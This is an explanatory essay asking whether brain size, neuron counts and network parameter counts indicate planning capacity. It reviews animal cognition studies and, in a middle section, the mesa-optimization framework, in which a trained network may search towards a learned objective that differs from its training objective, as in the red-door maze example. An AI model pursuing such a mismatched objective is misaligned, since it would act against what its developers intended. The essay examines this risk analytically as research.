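# Brain size, neuron counts and parameter count as proxies for planning capacity

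## What do brain size and parameter count stand in for?

Brain size is one of the oldest measures that biologists use to compare how flexibly animals think. It is a proxy, an easily measured quantity that researchers use in place of one that is hard to measure. They can estimate a brain's volume from the skull, but they cannot tell from the anatomy how well the animal planned. More recently, some biologists have turned to counting neurons. In AI safety, some people argue that conditions that led animals to evolve planning may also lead artificial neural networks, the trained systems behind current AI, to learn it. In these arguments, the number of parameters in a network (the numbers that training adjusts) takes the place of brain size.

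Corvids are a difficult case for brain size as a proxy, because some of them match great apes on a test of self-control with much smaller brains. A New Caledonian crow's brain has a volume of 7.3 cubic centimetres, compared with 368 for a chimpanzee's. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) put food inside a transparent tube. To get it, a bird had to reach round to an open end instead of pecking at the wall in front of the food. Five ravens made no mistakes in ten trials each, matching the chimpanzees' perfect score in an earlier study, although a chimpanzee's brain is some 25 times larger than a raven's. Jackdaws, with brains of 5.2 cubic centimetres, succeeded in 97% of trials and gorillas in 94.4%. The task tests whether an animal can hold back a tempting movement. Planning probably depends on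 that ability but is much more demanding, so these results don't show whether crows plan.

Biologists want to measure mental capacity largely to find out what large brains are for. Neural tissue uses a lot of energy. According to *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022), the human brain accounts for about 20% of resting energy use in adults and about 66% at its childhood peak. Ecological hypotheses hold that large brains make up for this energy use by helping animals solve problems such as remembering where fruit grows. The social brain hypothesis attributes large brains to the demands of group life, though *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* defends a strict form in which animals live in groups to solve an ecological problem by cooperating. When Grabowski and colleagues tested both ideas on 128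 primate species, they found some support for each. Species with more complex social lives had relatively larger brains, leaf-eaters had relatively smaller ones, and the best model explained 31% of the variation in brain size that body mass did not explain. Octopuses, squid and their relatives fit the social account badly because many of them live mostly alone, and *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) linked their brain size to habitat instead. All of these studies treat brain size as a sign of some ability to handle hard problems, so if it is a poor sign, they explain how brain size evolved but not how intelligence did.

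The argument from animals to AI has four steps. First, a selection pressure, meaning a feature of an environment or training regime that rewards some abilities over others, favours planning. Second, planning needs capacity. Third, capacity shows as size, whether in grams, neurons or parameters. Fourth, planning in a trained network may amount to mesa-optimization, in which a learned system runs its own search, guided by its own objective. Each step can fail separately. A habitat may be so simple that a fixed routine works as well as planning. An efficient search method may need little capacity. An animal may have a large brain because it has a large body. A network may plan without having anything that could properly be called an objective. Evidence for one step therefore doesn't establish the next. For example, showing that savannas favour planners would not show that planners have big brains.

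### Planning, heuristics and habit

Planning means choosing an action by forming possible courses of action and evaluating their predicted consequences. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) turned this definition into three requirements they could check inside a small network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent must form plans, which are sequences of possible future actions, it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence how it acts. An agent that works out a route and then ignores it fails the third requirement, and one that replays a stored route without checking where it leads fails the second.

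Older definitions in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, also required an explicit world model, a component that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. Bush and colleagues dropped this condition because the network they studied has no such component. They require only that the agent predict consequences somehow, which also makes the definition easier to apply to animals. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) defines planning in much the same way but adds that the planner selects the course with the highest expected value, which brings in something like an objective.

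*Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* (Pereira, Godinho and colleagues, 2026) describes a maze for mice that helps show how planning differs from habit and other heuristics. The maze has 36 small towers in a six-by-six grid, joined by removable walkways. On each trial a light comes on at one tower, where the mouse can collect water. Suppose the lit tower is a little to the east, but the only walkway in that direction leads to a dead end and the real route starts by going west. A mouse acting on habit makes the turn it has usually made at this spot. A mouse following a heuristic, a learned rule that maps a situation to an action without comparing possible futures, might head towards the light and get stuck. (A habit is also a heuristic in this sense, fixed by repetition.) A mouse that plans considers both directions, foresees that only the western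 route reaches the tower, and goes west.

Pereira and colleagues changed the start and goal on every trial, so habit was of little use, and they used a computer to pick two of the layouts so that heading for the light would often be a mistake. The mice still strongly favoured the shortest path, and on those two layouts their choices were well above chance on the first day. Habit and simple light-following are therefore poor explanations. The results do not quite show planning as Bush and colleagues define it, because the experiment recorded the mice's choices and not any plans behind them. A mouse could perhaps have learned roughly how many steps separate each pair of towers, and then moved to reduce the number of steps to the goal, without ever considering a whole route.

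Planning also takes a lot of computation. Kuperwajs and colleagues note that K options at each of N steps give K^N possible sequences. An animal that can move in four directions faces 4,096 sequences if it looks six moves ahead and about 268 million if it looks fourteen ahead. People manage by dropping unpromising branches early and limiting how far they look, so the capacity needed for planning depends heavily on how the planner searches. Habit avoids nearly all of this computation but adapts slowly when circumstances change.

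In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) simulated a prey animal crossing a grid to safety while a predator hunted it, to find out in which habitats planning helps. In one version the prey planned, simulating up to 5,000 future states before each move. In the other it acted from habit, picking a complete path that had worked before and following it to the end, whatever the predator did. The two survived about equally often on open ground and in dense clutter. The planning prey survived clearly more often at middling levels of clutter, where patches of cover alternate with open space, somewhat like a savanna, and the best way out depends on what the predator does next. Both had advantages, since the planning prey had a complete map and an accurate model of the predator, and the habit-driven prey started with paths that the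 planner had already found. This is only a simulation, but it suggests that pressure towards planning comes from a particular kind of environment and not from danger or difficulty in general.

### Neurons, synapses and parameters

Neurons are the cells that carry signals through a brain. They meet at synapses, where electrical activity in one neuron usually triggers the release of chemicals that act on the next. *Dynamic Control of Synaptic Adhesion and Organizing Molecules in Synaptic Plasticity* reports that a human brain has hundreds of trillions of synapses. Synapses change over an animal's life, and those changes store much of what it learns.

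An artificial neural network consists of simple units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and another number called a bias, and passes on the total, usually after a simple transformation. The weights and biases are parameters, which USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for the US Congress, defines as the learned values that determine how a model processes inputs and generates outputs. A unit with three inputs therefore has four parameters. The number a unit passes on for a given input is its activation. A forward pass is one run of the whole computation from input to output.

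After training, a network's parameters normally stay the same from one forward pass to the next, while its activations depend on the input. Any plan the network forms for a particular maze must therefore be in its activations or in something it writes down. The parameters hold the procedure for making plans. Their number limits how complicated that procedure can be, but doesn't directly measure how much searching the network does on a given problem. A weight is also more like the strength of a synapse than like a neuron, so comparing parameter count with brain size or neuron count is itself debatable.

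Even among humans, a heavier brain does not always have more neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, re-examined the figure of 86 billion neurons and found that it rests on four male brains, which support only an average between 73 and 99 billion. Data from five elderly women give an average between 61 and 73 billion. Among those five, the brain with the most neurons was the second lightest and the one with the fewest was the second heaviest. Five brains are too few to show that size and neuron number are unrelated, and species differ far more than these women did, but the data are a reason not to treat a brain's weight as a measure of its neuron number.

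### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

The idea of mesa-optimization comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. This definition depends on the process inside the system, not the result. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap itself does none.

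Every trained network is produced by at least one optimizer, usually gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters step by step to improve the network's score on some criterion. Hubinger and colleagues call this process the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. The resulting network may be just a collection of heuristics. If it searches among options itself, they call it a mesa-optimizer (using *mesa* as the opposite of *meta*), and they call the criterion it uses to rank those options its mesa-objective.

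Training, rather than a programmer, produces the mesa-objective, and more than one objective may lead to good scores on the training data. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things do equally well. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent that seeks red things will navigate skilfully to the wrong place. The risk of this kind of mismatch is why it matters for safety whether a network is a mesa-optimizer.

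Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the distinction with evolution. Natural selection is the base optimizer, and genetic fitness is its objective. Plants rely on heuristics that selection has tuned. Human brains also search among options, and they judge those options by their own standards, so some people decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. That caution seems right. If human brains are mesa-optimizers, then a process that selects only on performance can produce one, but we can't infer from this how often gradient descent would do so or how large the network would have to be.

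One difference they mention is that natural selection acts on DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly, while gradient descent sets each parameter directly. Having to work through DNA favours compact designs, such as a general search procedure that can replace a long list of responses to particular situations. Gradient descent lacks this source of pressure towards search.

Their positive case for search in networks rests on the variety of the task. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training has no need to produce a search there, whereas human survival on the savanna did seem to benefit from one. Hubinger and colleagues put the point in a toy model that measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. It costs f(x) bits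 to produce a learned algorithm that can itself do x bits of search in whatever situation it meets. Training must divide the remaining bits among all N situations, so the total for each one is

(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that training picks the x that makes this total largest. One more bit of search is worth buying as long as it costs fewer than N bits of training. When N is small, tuned heuristics tend to win; as N grows, search does. The assumption that nothing useful carries over between situations is a strong one, and Hubinger and colleagues say themselves that several of their simplifications are questionable. Still, the model fits with what Mugan and MacIver found, since planning beat habit in their simulation where the right path differed from one encounter to the next.

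The same paper gives reasons to expect mesa-optimizers both in larger networks and in tightly size-limited ones. A larger network can represent more algorithms, so training is more likely to find a mesa-optimizer, provided that search helps with the task. But a tight limit on size pushes training towards compressed policies, such as search. Hubinger and colleagues also expect mesa-optimizers to be more likely in architectures that can store intermediate results and continue computing. On this account, a high parameter count makes it easier for a network to represent a mesa-optimizer but doesn't make a mesa-optimizer the best solution.

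Not every planner is clearly a mesa-optimizer, either. Bush and colleagues' requirements for planning include evaluation by predicted consequences, but not an explicit objective. A Sokoban network would still be planning if it abandoned a route because it predicted that a box would get stuck, even if it did so through a rule about stuck boxes and had no general standard for ranking routes. Whether it would also count as a mesa-optimizer depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represented", and Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. They are also unsure whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for what worries them most, a system that coherently pushes the world towards an unsafe goal.

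## Does a larger brain go with better problem solving?

An elephant's brain weighs 4.5 to 5 kg, three to four times as much as a human's, according to *The elephant brain in numbers*. Few biologists conclude that elephants are better problem solvers than people. The usual explanation is that a large body needs a large brain just to run it. *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans* sets out the reasoning: every kilogram of a mammal needs some brain tissue for basic functions such as regulating temperature, so only the tissue beyond that amount should count towards processing information. Bryer, Koopman and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity*, add that bigger bodies need more tissue for sensation and movement. This is the case for using relative brain size, which compares the size of an animal's brain with the size expected for its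 body.

### The encephalization quotient

In 1973 the psychologist Harry Jerison turned this idea into a number, the encephalization quotient or EQ. It divides an animal's brain mass by the brain mass expected from its body mass:

EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

Both masses are in grams. An animal with an EQ of 1 has exactly the brain mass that the formula predicts. Because of the exponent, expected brain mass grows more slowly than body mass, so a mammal eight times as heavy as another should have a brain four times as heavy.

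| Animal | Brain mass | Body mass | Expected brain mass | EQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,350 g | 64 kg | 192 g | 7.0 |
| Capuchin monkey | 69 g | 3 kg | 25 g | 2.8 |
| Gorilla | 508 g | 125 kg | 300 g | 1.7 |

The capuchin and gorilla brain masses are the volumes that Kabadayi and colleagues list, multiplied by the tissue density that Bryer and colleagues use, 1.036 grams per cubic centimetre. The human brain mass and all three body masses are round, typical figures. The gorilla's body mass is the least certain, since males weigh about twice as much as females. With the same brain mass, a gorilla would have an EQ of 2.3 at 80 kg and 1.4 at 170 kg, both lower than the capuchin's.

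EQ became popular partly because it ranks humans first. It also gives the African elephant only 1.3, about the same as a camel or a squirrel. But it ranks the capuchin well above the gorilla, although gorillas did better in at least two kinds of test. *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?* (Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson, 2006) collected results from many older experiments on primates. In tests of working out which of several crossed strings was attached to food, gorillas ranked fourth of ten genera (groups of closely related species) and capuchins ninth. In tests of how well animals switch when the rewarded choice changes, gorillas tied for first of eleven and capuchins tied for sixth. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* cites the same two animals as a failure of EQ.

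Part of the trouble is that EQ is a ratio. By the formula, the gorilla has 208 g more brain than its body needs and the capuchin only 44 g. The gorilla therefore has nearly five times as much spare tissue despite its lower EQ, which matters if the spare tissue is what helps an animal think.

### Absolute size in primates

Deaner and colleagues wanted to know whether some primates do better than others across the board. They gathered results for 24 genera on nine kinds of problem. In one, the animal had to work a piece of food along a bent wire, sometimes by first pushing it away. In others it had to pick the odd object out of three, or remember where an experimenter had hidden food. Laboratories had run these tests in different ways, so Deaner and colleagues ranked the genera within each procedure and fitted a model to the ranks. In the model, the performance of genus i in procedure j is

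Z_ij = θ_i + η_i,g(j) + ε_ij

where θ is the general ability of the genus, η is any special strength or weakness it has at that kind of problem, and ε is noise. General ability alone put 194 of 229 pairs of genera in the right order, and adding the special strengths did not improve on that. Great apes came out clearly ahead of the other groups. Some comparisons rested on very few animals (one memory test included a single gorilla), and although the wire problems may call for planning, most of the others don't obviously do so. The general score is probably closer to a measure of flexible learning.

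Deaner and three colleagues followed this up in 2007 by comparing how well eight measures of brain size predicted the general score. According to Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!*, the overall sizes of the brain and the neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain, predicted it well, but the measures that controlled for body size did not. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, a 2022 review, describes a similar pattern across primate studies in general, in which absolute brain size or relative neocortex size predicts cognition better than relative brain size does.

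Deaner thought some correction for body size was probably necessary. Without one, brain size would predict that elephants and whales are smarter than people. Men also have larger brains than women on average, with no consistent difference in IQ. But Deaner thought controlling for body size completely was a mistake, because larger species may really be smarter and a full correction would hide that.

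*A farewell to EQ*, published in 2021, estimates the correction for body size by comparing males and females in primate species where the sexes differ greatly in size. If the sexes are equally capable, which seems reasonable, the difference between their brains shows how much extra brain a heavier body needs. The resulting exponent is about 0.27, far below Jerison's 2/3. On the masses in the table, a gorilla weighs about 42 times as much as a capuchin. To match the capuchin's relative brain size, its brain would have to be 12 times as heavy with an exponent of 2/3, but only 2.7 times as heavy with 0.27. It is in fact 7.4 times as heavy, so the gorilla ranks below the capuchin with the first exponent and above it with the second. A ranking by relative brain size therefore depends heavily on the exponent.

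### Self-control in 36 species

Primates are a narrow sample. In *The evolution of self-control*, MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species, including 23 species of primates and seven of birds. The first was the cylinder task, the transparent-tube test that Kabadayi and colleagues later gave to their crows. The animal practises on an opaque tube, then gets a transparent one, and fails a trial if its first move is to hit the wall. In the second, the A-not-B task, the animal repeatedly finds food under one container, then watches the experimenter move the food to another. It fails if it searches the first container.

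Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success. Kabadayi and colleagues note that relative brain size had no significant effect across all 36 species, and that it predicted success among the primates, but less strongly than absolute size did.

Some species still scored far higher or lower than expected for their brain size. In the cylinder task, coyotes, with brains of 85 cubic centimetres, scored 95%, the same as bonobos, with brains four times as large. Domestic dogs have brains about as large as coyotes' but scored 79%. Wolves, with larger brains than either, scored 77%, about the same as western scrub jays, with brains of 2.9 cubic centimetres.

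A 2025 reanalysis, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds*, points out that in MacLean's data brain size correlated significantly with inhibition in monkeys and apes but not in the other mammals. This is a good reason not to treat MacLean's result as a rule for mammals in general. Monkeys and apes were also the only animals to beat chance in the A-not-B task, but this is weaker evidence because each animal had only one trial and very few species of birds and rodents took part.

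Kabadayi and colleagues also combined their three crow species with MacLean's seven birds. Among these ten species, absolute and relative brain volume both predicted success, but absolute volume was the better predictor. Absolute size is a poor predictor when birds are compared with apes, since ravens and jackdaws scored as well as apes with far larger brains. Chappell (2016) concludes in *Bird brains* that absolute size helps explain differences within a group of related animals but not between groups. One possible reason is that birds have much more densely packed neurons than mammals.

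### What the cylinder task measures

An animal can pass the cylinder task without planning. It only has to withhold a direct reach and go to the side, a movement it has just practised with the opaque tube, so an animal that ignored the sight of the food and repeated its habit would get a perfect score. The A-not-B task does penalize habit, but an animal can still pass it without planning by going to the place where it last saw the food.

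Some researchers doubt that these tasks measure self-control. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, praised the scale of MacLean's data but argued that the conclusion gives no insight into how self-control evolved. In most research on self-control, the term means giving up a small reward now for a larger one later, and neither task offers that choice. Kabadayi and colleagues agree, and say the cylinder task measures "motor self-regulation", a simpler skill that self-control partly depends on.

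Great apes and crows are good at both waiting for larger rewards and the cylinder task, which is some support for a link between the two skills. Parrots are also good at waiting for larger rewards, but in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* (2017) they did much worse than crows in the cylinder task and improved with practice. They may have poor motor self-regulation, or the task may not measure it well.

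Experience and cylinder size also affect the scores. Four of MacLean's seven bird species improved over their ten trials, perhaps because they were still learning about transparent surfaces. *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* (Bobrowicz and Osvath, 2018) found that domestic cats could match great apes and crows when the cylinder was large but succeeded less often when it was small, so the choice of cylinder can change where cats rank.

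Kabadayi and colleagues' birds had known transparent objects since they were young and did not improve over the trials, so unfamiliarity with the tube can't have held them back. It may have held back other species, though, which makes the comparison less fair. Even the crows' few errors were ambiguous, since some birds nudged the cylinder or seemed to be exploring how it was attached instead of grabbing at the food.

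### Carnivores and a puzzle box

In a different test, described in *Brain size predicts problem-solving ability in mammalian carnivores*, Benson-Amram and colleagues (2016) gave 140 zoo animals from 39 species a closed metal box of food that opened with a latch. Species with large brains for their body size were more likely to get the food.

Opening a latched box looks more like problem solving than reaching around a tube does. Bryer and colleagues also list tool use, innovation and social learning among the abilities that other researchers have found to go with relative brain size. But an animal can open the box by pulling and biting at it until the latch comes loose, so success doesn't require planning, and persistence or dexterity may matter as much as insight.

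Relative brain size is also an awkward measure for carnivores. *Why big brains?* cites evidence that carnivores' brain size has lagged behind their body size over evolutionary time. If so, a species may have a small brain for its size only because its body grew recently and its brain has not caught up.

### How the body changes relative brain size

EQ assumes that one line relates brain mass to body mass in all mammals. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* (Willemet, 2013) gives a simple example of how EQ can mislead if this is false. When a single line is drawn through monkeys, apes and insect-eating mammals such as shrews, the largest-brained monkeys and apes fall below it and the smallest-brained insect-eaters fall above it. These monkeys and apes then seem to have smaller brains than expected, and these insect-eaters larger ones, because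 one line has been used for two different relationships.

In *The evolution of mammalian brain size* (2021), Smaers, Rothman and colleagues tested the assumption with brain and body masses for 1,311 living and 107 extinct species. They found 30 distinct relationships between brain and body mass. The exponent was 0.51 in the earliest mammals and many of their descendants, 0.23 in great apes and in seals and sea lions, and 1.10 in humans and their extinct relatives. With the great apes' exponent, an ape eight times as heavy as another would have a brain only 1.6 times as heavy, whereas Jerison's formula predicts four times. A very large ape will therefore have a low EQ even if its brain is normal for a great ape of its size.

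Many of these shifts came mainly from changes in body size. Seals and sea lions vary widely in body size but much less in brain size, probably because their move into the water favoured a range of body sizes. Most of them are large, so a formula for all mammals gives them small relative brains, and it would be easy to conclude that selection had reduced their intelligence. Early toothed whales went the other way. Their bodies and brains both shrank, but their bodies shrank faster, so their relative brain size went up while their brains got smaller. (The fossils leave some doubt about this sequence.)

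Smaers and colleagues also compare a polar bear with a California sea lion. The two have similar body masses, and the bear's brain is twice as large. But compared with the regions that handle basic bodily and sensory functions, the sea lion has 3.6 times as much volume in regions associated with higher cognition. Sea lions can learn vocalizations, but scientists have hardly tested polar bears, so nobody can say which solves problems better. The example does show that brains can differ greatly in composition in ways that their absolute or relative size doesn't reveal.

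Smaers and colleagues do not deny that brain size is associated with cognition, but they object that relative brain size mixes the history of the brain with that of the body. They recommend comparing particular brain regions instead. They also hold that relative brain size is comparable only between groups with similar exponents, which rules out many of the comparisons people most want to make, including humans with other great apes.

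### Is whole-brain size the right thing to measure?

In *Beyond Brain Size*, Logan, Avin and colleagues (2018) go further and question whether whole-brain size is a useful measure at all. They list nine assumptions behind the usual brain-size comparisons, including that brain regions grow in step with the whole brain, that brain size reflects the number of neurons, and that behaviour reveals cognitive ability unambiguously. They argue that evidence already contradicts many of these assumptions. They also object that researchers have never defined "complex cognition" well enough to measure it. The term could mean using more neurons, using neurons in certain regions, or changing connections quickly when a task changes, and a brain that does one of these may not do the others.

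Breeding experiments test this more directly than comparisons between species. Researchers bred guppies for large or small brains and produced lines whose relative brain sizes differed by about 15%. The lines differed in some learning tests, which is evidence that brain size itself can matter. But Logan and colleagues point out that nearly all of these differences depended on the fish's sex or on the test used.

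Learning can also improve without any obvious change in brain size. When researchers gave mice the human version of FOXP2, a gene involved in language, certain cells deep in the brain developed differently and the mice did better on some learning tasks, though the overall size and shape of their brains hardly changed. If evolution often works through local changes like this, much of the difference between good and poor problem solvers will not show up in brain size. Logan and colleagues therefore favour studying specific behaviours and the brain structures behind them in closely related species.

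They draw a similar lesson from machine learning. More hardware may improve a program that plays the board game Go, but a better algorithm may improve it more on the same hardware.

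## Do neuron counts predict cognition better?

Neuron density varies widely between species. According to *The elephant brain in numbers*, a milligram of grey matter from the cerebral cortex contains about 3,700 neurons in an African elephant, 21,000 in a human and up to 122,000 in a mouse. If neurons do most of the brain's computing, neuron counts should be better than brain weight for comparing species, and they might explain how small-brained crows can match apes in cognition.

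### How biologists count neurons

Stereology, the traditional way to estimate how many neurons a brain has, involves counting cells in thin slices under a microscope and scaling up. This is slow, especially for large brains. In 2005 the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a quicker method, the isotropic fractionator, which turns brain tissue into a uniform ("isotropic") liquid.

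A researcher first preserves the brain, cuts out one region and grinds it up in detergent. The detergent dissolves the cells' outer membranes but leaves their nuclei whole. The researcher adds a dye that makes DNA glow under the microscope, shakes the liquid so that the nuclei spread evenly, and counts the nuclei in a few small samples. This gives the total number of cells, but many of them are supporting cells. To find the neurons, the researcher adds an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of neurons, and checks what share of the nuclei carry this label. Then

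neurons = nuclei per sample × (total volume / sample volume) × share of nuclei with the label

Suppose there are 40 millilitres of liquid and each 0.01-millilitre sample contains 500 nuclei on average. Then the region had 2 million cells. If 300 of every 500 nuclei carry the label, 60% of those cells, or 1.2 million, were neurons.

*Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons Across but Not Within Cohorts Raised in Different Growth Conditions* points out that the calculation assumes no cells get lost and every cell has exactly one nucleus. The label also misses a few kinds of neuron, but *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* describes them as too rare to affect comparisons between species and reports that the results agree with careful stereology. Birds need extra care because their red blood cells, unlike those of mammals, have nuclei. A bigger limitation is that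 grinding destroys the brain's wiring, so the method can't show which neurons were connected or how many synapses each one had.

### Small brains with many neurons

*Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016) used this method to show that parrots and songbirds (a group that includes crows) have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Chappell suggests that flight favoured light brains with small, tightly packed neurons.

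Birds also have more of their neurons in the pallium than mammals do. The pallium is the upper part of the forebrain, and in mammals it includes the cerebral cortex. Mammals have 0.26 neurons in the pallium for every neuron in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Parrots have 1.6 and songbirds about one, according to *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*.

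A blue-and-yellow macaw has 3.1 billion neurons in a brain of about 21 g, and a squirrel monkey has 3.2 billion in about 30 g. These are whole-brain figures from AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence across differing cortical architectures* (2019). Most arguments about cognition use the pallium alone, where the counts look quite different:

| Animal | Neurons in the pallium |
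|---|---|
| Human | 16.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 7.4 billion |
| African elephant | 5.6 billion |
| Kea (a New Zealand parrot) | 1.28 billion |
| Raven | 1.2 billion |
| Rook | 0.82 billion |
| Carrion crow | 0.67 billion |
| Hooded crow | 0.60 billion |
| Ostrich | 0.42 billion |
| Chicken | 0.12 billion |
| Pigeon | 0.08 billion |

The human and elephant figures come from *The elephant brain in numbers* and cover the cerebral cortex. The chimpanzee, kea and raven figures come from *Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024). The rest are double the single-hemisphere counts in *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species* (Ströckens, Neves and colleagues, 2022). Birds that do well in experiments, such as ravens and keas, have far more pallial neurons than pigeons and chickens. But a raven still has only a sixth as many as a chimpanzee,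 so dense packing only partly makes up for crows having smaller brains than apes.

### Do birds with more neurons innovate more?

According to *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues, 2025), only one study so far has linked measured neuron counts to cognition while controlling for how closely the species are related. Relatedness matters because close relatives resemble each other in many ways, so data from ten species of crow can't be treated as ten independent pieces of evidence.

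That study, published in 2022, collected neuron counts for 111 bird species and took its behavioural data from a database of more than 4,400 published reports of wild birds eating a new food or feeding in a new way. *Palaeognath birds innovate to solve a novel foraging problem* (Clark, Burdass and colleagues, 2025) lists 35 of these innovations for ravens, 19 of them new techniques, 13 for rooks, and one, a new food, for ostriches. People watch some birds much more than others, so the 2022 analysis adjusted for the number of papers on each species, the size of its range and whether it lives in towns, among other things. The analysis left out owls, which are hard to observe at night.

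Birds with more neurons innovated more, even after adjustment for body mass. Neuron counts in the pallium, and to a lesser extent the cerebellum, predicted innovation better than counts in the brainstem, which is less involved in cognition. Birds with more densely packed neurons innovated less, probably because small brains tend to be the most densely packed.

These results also help explain why both absolute and relative brain size can predict innovation. Both partly reflect the number of pallial neurons. In the most innovative groups, such as crows and parrots, the number of pallial neurons rises unusually fast with body size. Because the pallium makes up much of the brain, the extra neurons make the brain larger both in grams and relative to the body. A bird whose brain is large only because its body is large has far fewer of these extra neurons.

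This is probably the best evidence for neuron counts, but innovation in the wild is a loose measure of cognition. Without any planning, a bird may try a new food because it is bold or hungry, or find a new technique by trial and error. Caspar and colleagues also caution that the result may not hold for other animals or other abilities.

### Which neurons matter?

Ströckens and colleagues suspected that even the pallium is too broad a category. Parts of it mainly handle sensation or movement, while associative areas link the two. In birds the associative areas are the mesopallium and nidopallium (though a small part of the nidopallium is sensory). The researchers counted neurons in crows, rooks, pigeons, chickens and ostriches, using four birds of each species.

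The ostrich was the critical case because it has the largest brain of any living bird but is not known for intelligence. Its forebrain weighs 8.2 g per hemisphere, about three times as much as a crow's, but has only 208 million pallial neurons per hemisphere. The three corvids had 302 to 409 million, though only the rook's difference from the ostrich was statistically significant. The difference was larger in the two associative areas combined, where the ostrich had 124 million neurons and the corvids had 238 to 330 million. Ostriches and corvids had similar numbers in the hyperpallium, which mostly processes vision.

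The case for associative neurons in particular depends heavily on the ostrich. Crows, pigeons and chickens divide their neurons among brain regions in similar proportions, so total pallial counts and associative counts rank them in much the same order. The rankings differ only when the ostrich is included, and nobody had tested ostriches' cognition experimentally when Ströckens and colleagues published.

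Clark and colleagues have since given four ostriches, three emus and two rheas a wheel to turn until a hole in it lined up with food. All three emus and one rhea solved it, and no ostrich moved the wheel. But the ostriches hardly touched it, and they took only 7 of the 16 pieces of lettuce they could have had without turning anything. They may not have wanted the food, so it is still unclear whether ostriches are poor problem solvers.

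*The elephant brain in numbers* found 257 billion neurons in the brain of one adult male elephant, three times the human average, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum. The elephant's cerebral cortex has twice the mass of a human's but only a third as many neurons. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the huge cerebellum may serve the trunk or communication by very low-pitched sound, and they conclude that the number of neurons in the cortex sets humans apart.

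This conclusion fits the data, but the researchers reached it after seeing the counts. They had previously proposed that the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum correlates best with cognitive ability, and on that measure the elephant would rank far above humans. Choosing the brain region after knowing which animal should rank highest makes this a weak test of whether neuron counts predict cognition. A better test would be an animal with more cortical neurons than a human. Whales once seemed to have more, and Caspar and colleagues had used them as an argument against neuron counts. They withdrew the argument after new data from a minke whale suggested that earlier studies had greatly overestimated whales' cortical neurons.

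### Apes, crows and pigeons

Comparisons between apes, corvids and pigeons are harder to reconcile with neuron counts. A review compared how all three did on very similar tests in five areas of cognition: short-term memory, knowing that hidden objects still exist, abstract number, recognizing written words, and self-recognition. Apes and corvids did equally well in all five, and pigeons reached the same level in three. In the table, a chimpanzee has six times as many pallial neurons as a raven and over ninety times as many as a pigeon.

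The reviewers concluded that neuron counts are poor predictors of what an animal can eventually do, but better predictors of how fast it learns and how flexibly it applies a rule to new situations. Güntürkün and colleagues report that pigeons need more trials to learn a task, need more examples to grasp an abstract rule, and have trouble transferring what they know to other kinds of stimuli.

The tests may be part of the problem. Ströckens and colleagues note that corvids and great apes both perform at ceiling on them, so the tests cannot show which is better. Measures of learning speed avoid this problem, but they don't measure planning, since an animal can learn quickly from reward without comparing possible futures. Transferring a rule to a new situation seems closer to planning, though it doesn't require looking ahead either.

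Counts of associative neurons may explain some differences in cognition that total counts do not. Ströckens and colleagues estimate that a chimpanzee has fewer than 300 million neurons per hemisphere in its prefrontal cortex, a region important for decisions and working memory. That is roughly as many as the corvids they studied have in their associative areas. Güntürkün and colleagues admit that the comparison is not entirely fair, because mammals also have associative neurons outside the prefrontal cortex.

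They therefore propose four features that complex cognition may need, and only one of them is a count:

- a large number of associative neurons in the pallium
- an area that works like the mammalian prefrontal cortex
- a dense supply of dopamine, a chemical that helps signal which actions succeeded, to the associative areas
- groups of neurons that hold information in working memory through changing bursts of activity

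The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 324 million years ago, and Güntürkün and colleagues argue that the two groups evolved these features separately. If so, there may be few other ways to build a clever brain. The researchers call their list of features speculative and expect it to grow. The list also does less to explain why some birds outperform others. Pigeons have a prefrontal-like area too, and even crocodiles have a tiny one with a dense dopamine supply, so having such an area cannot be enough.

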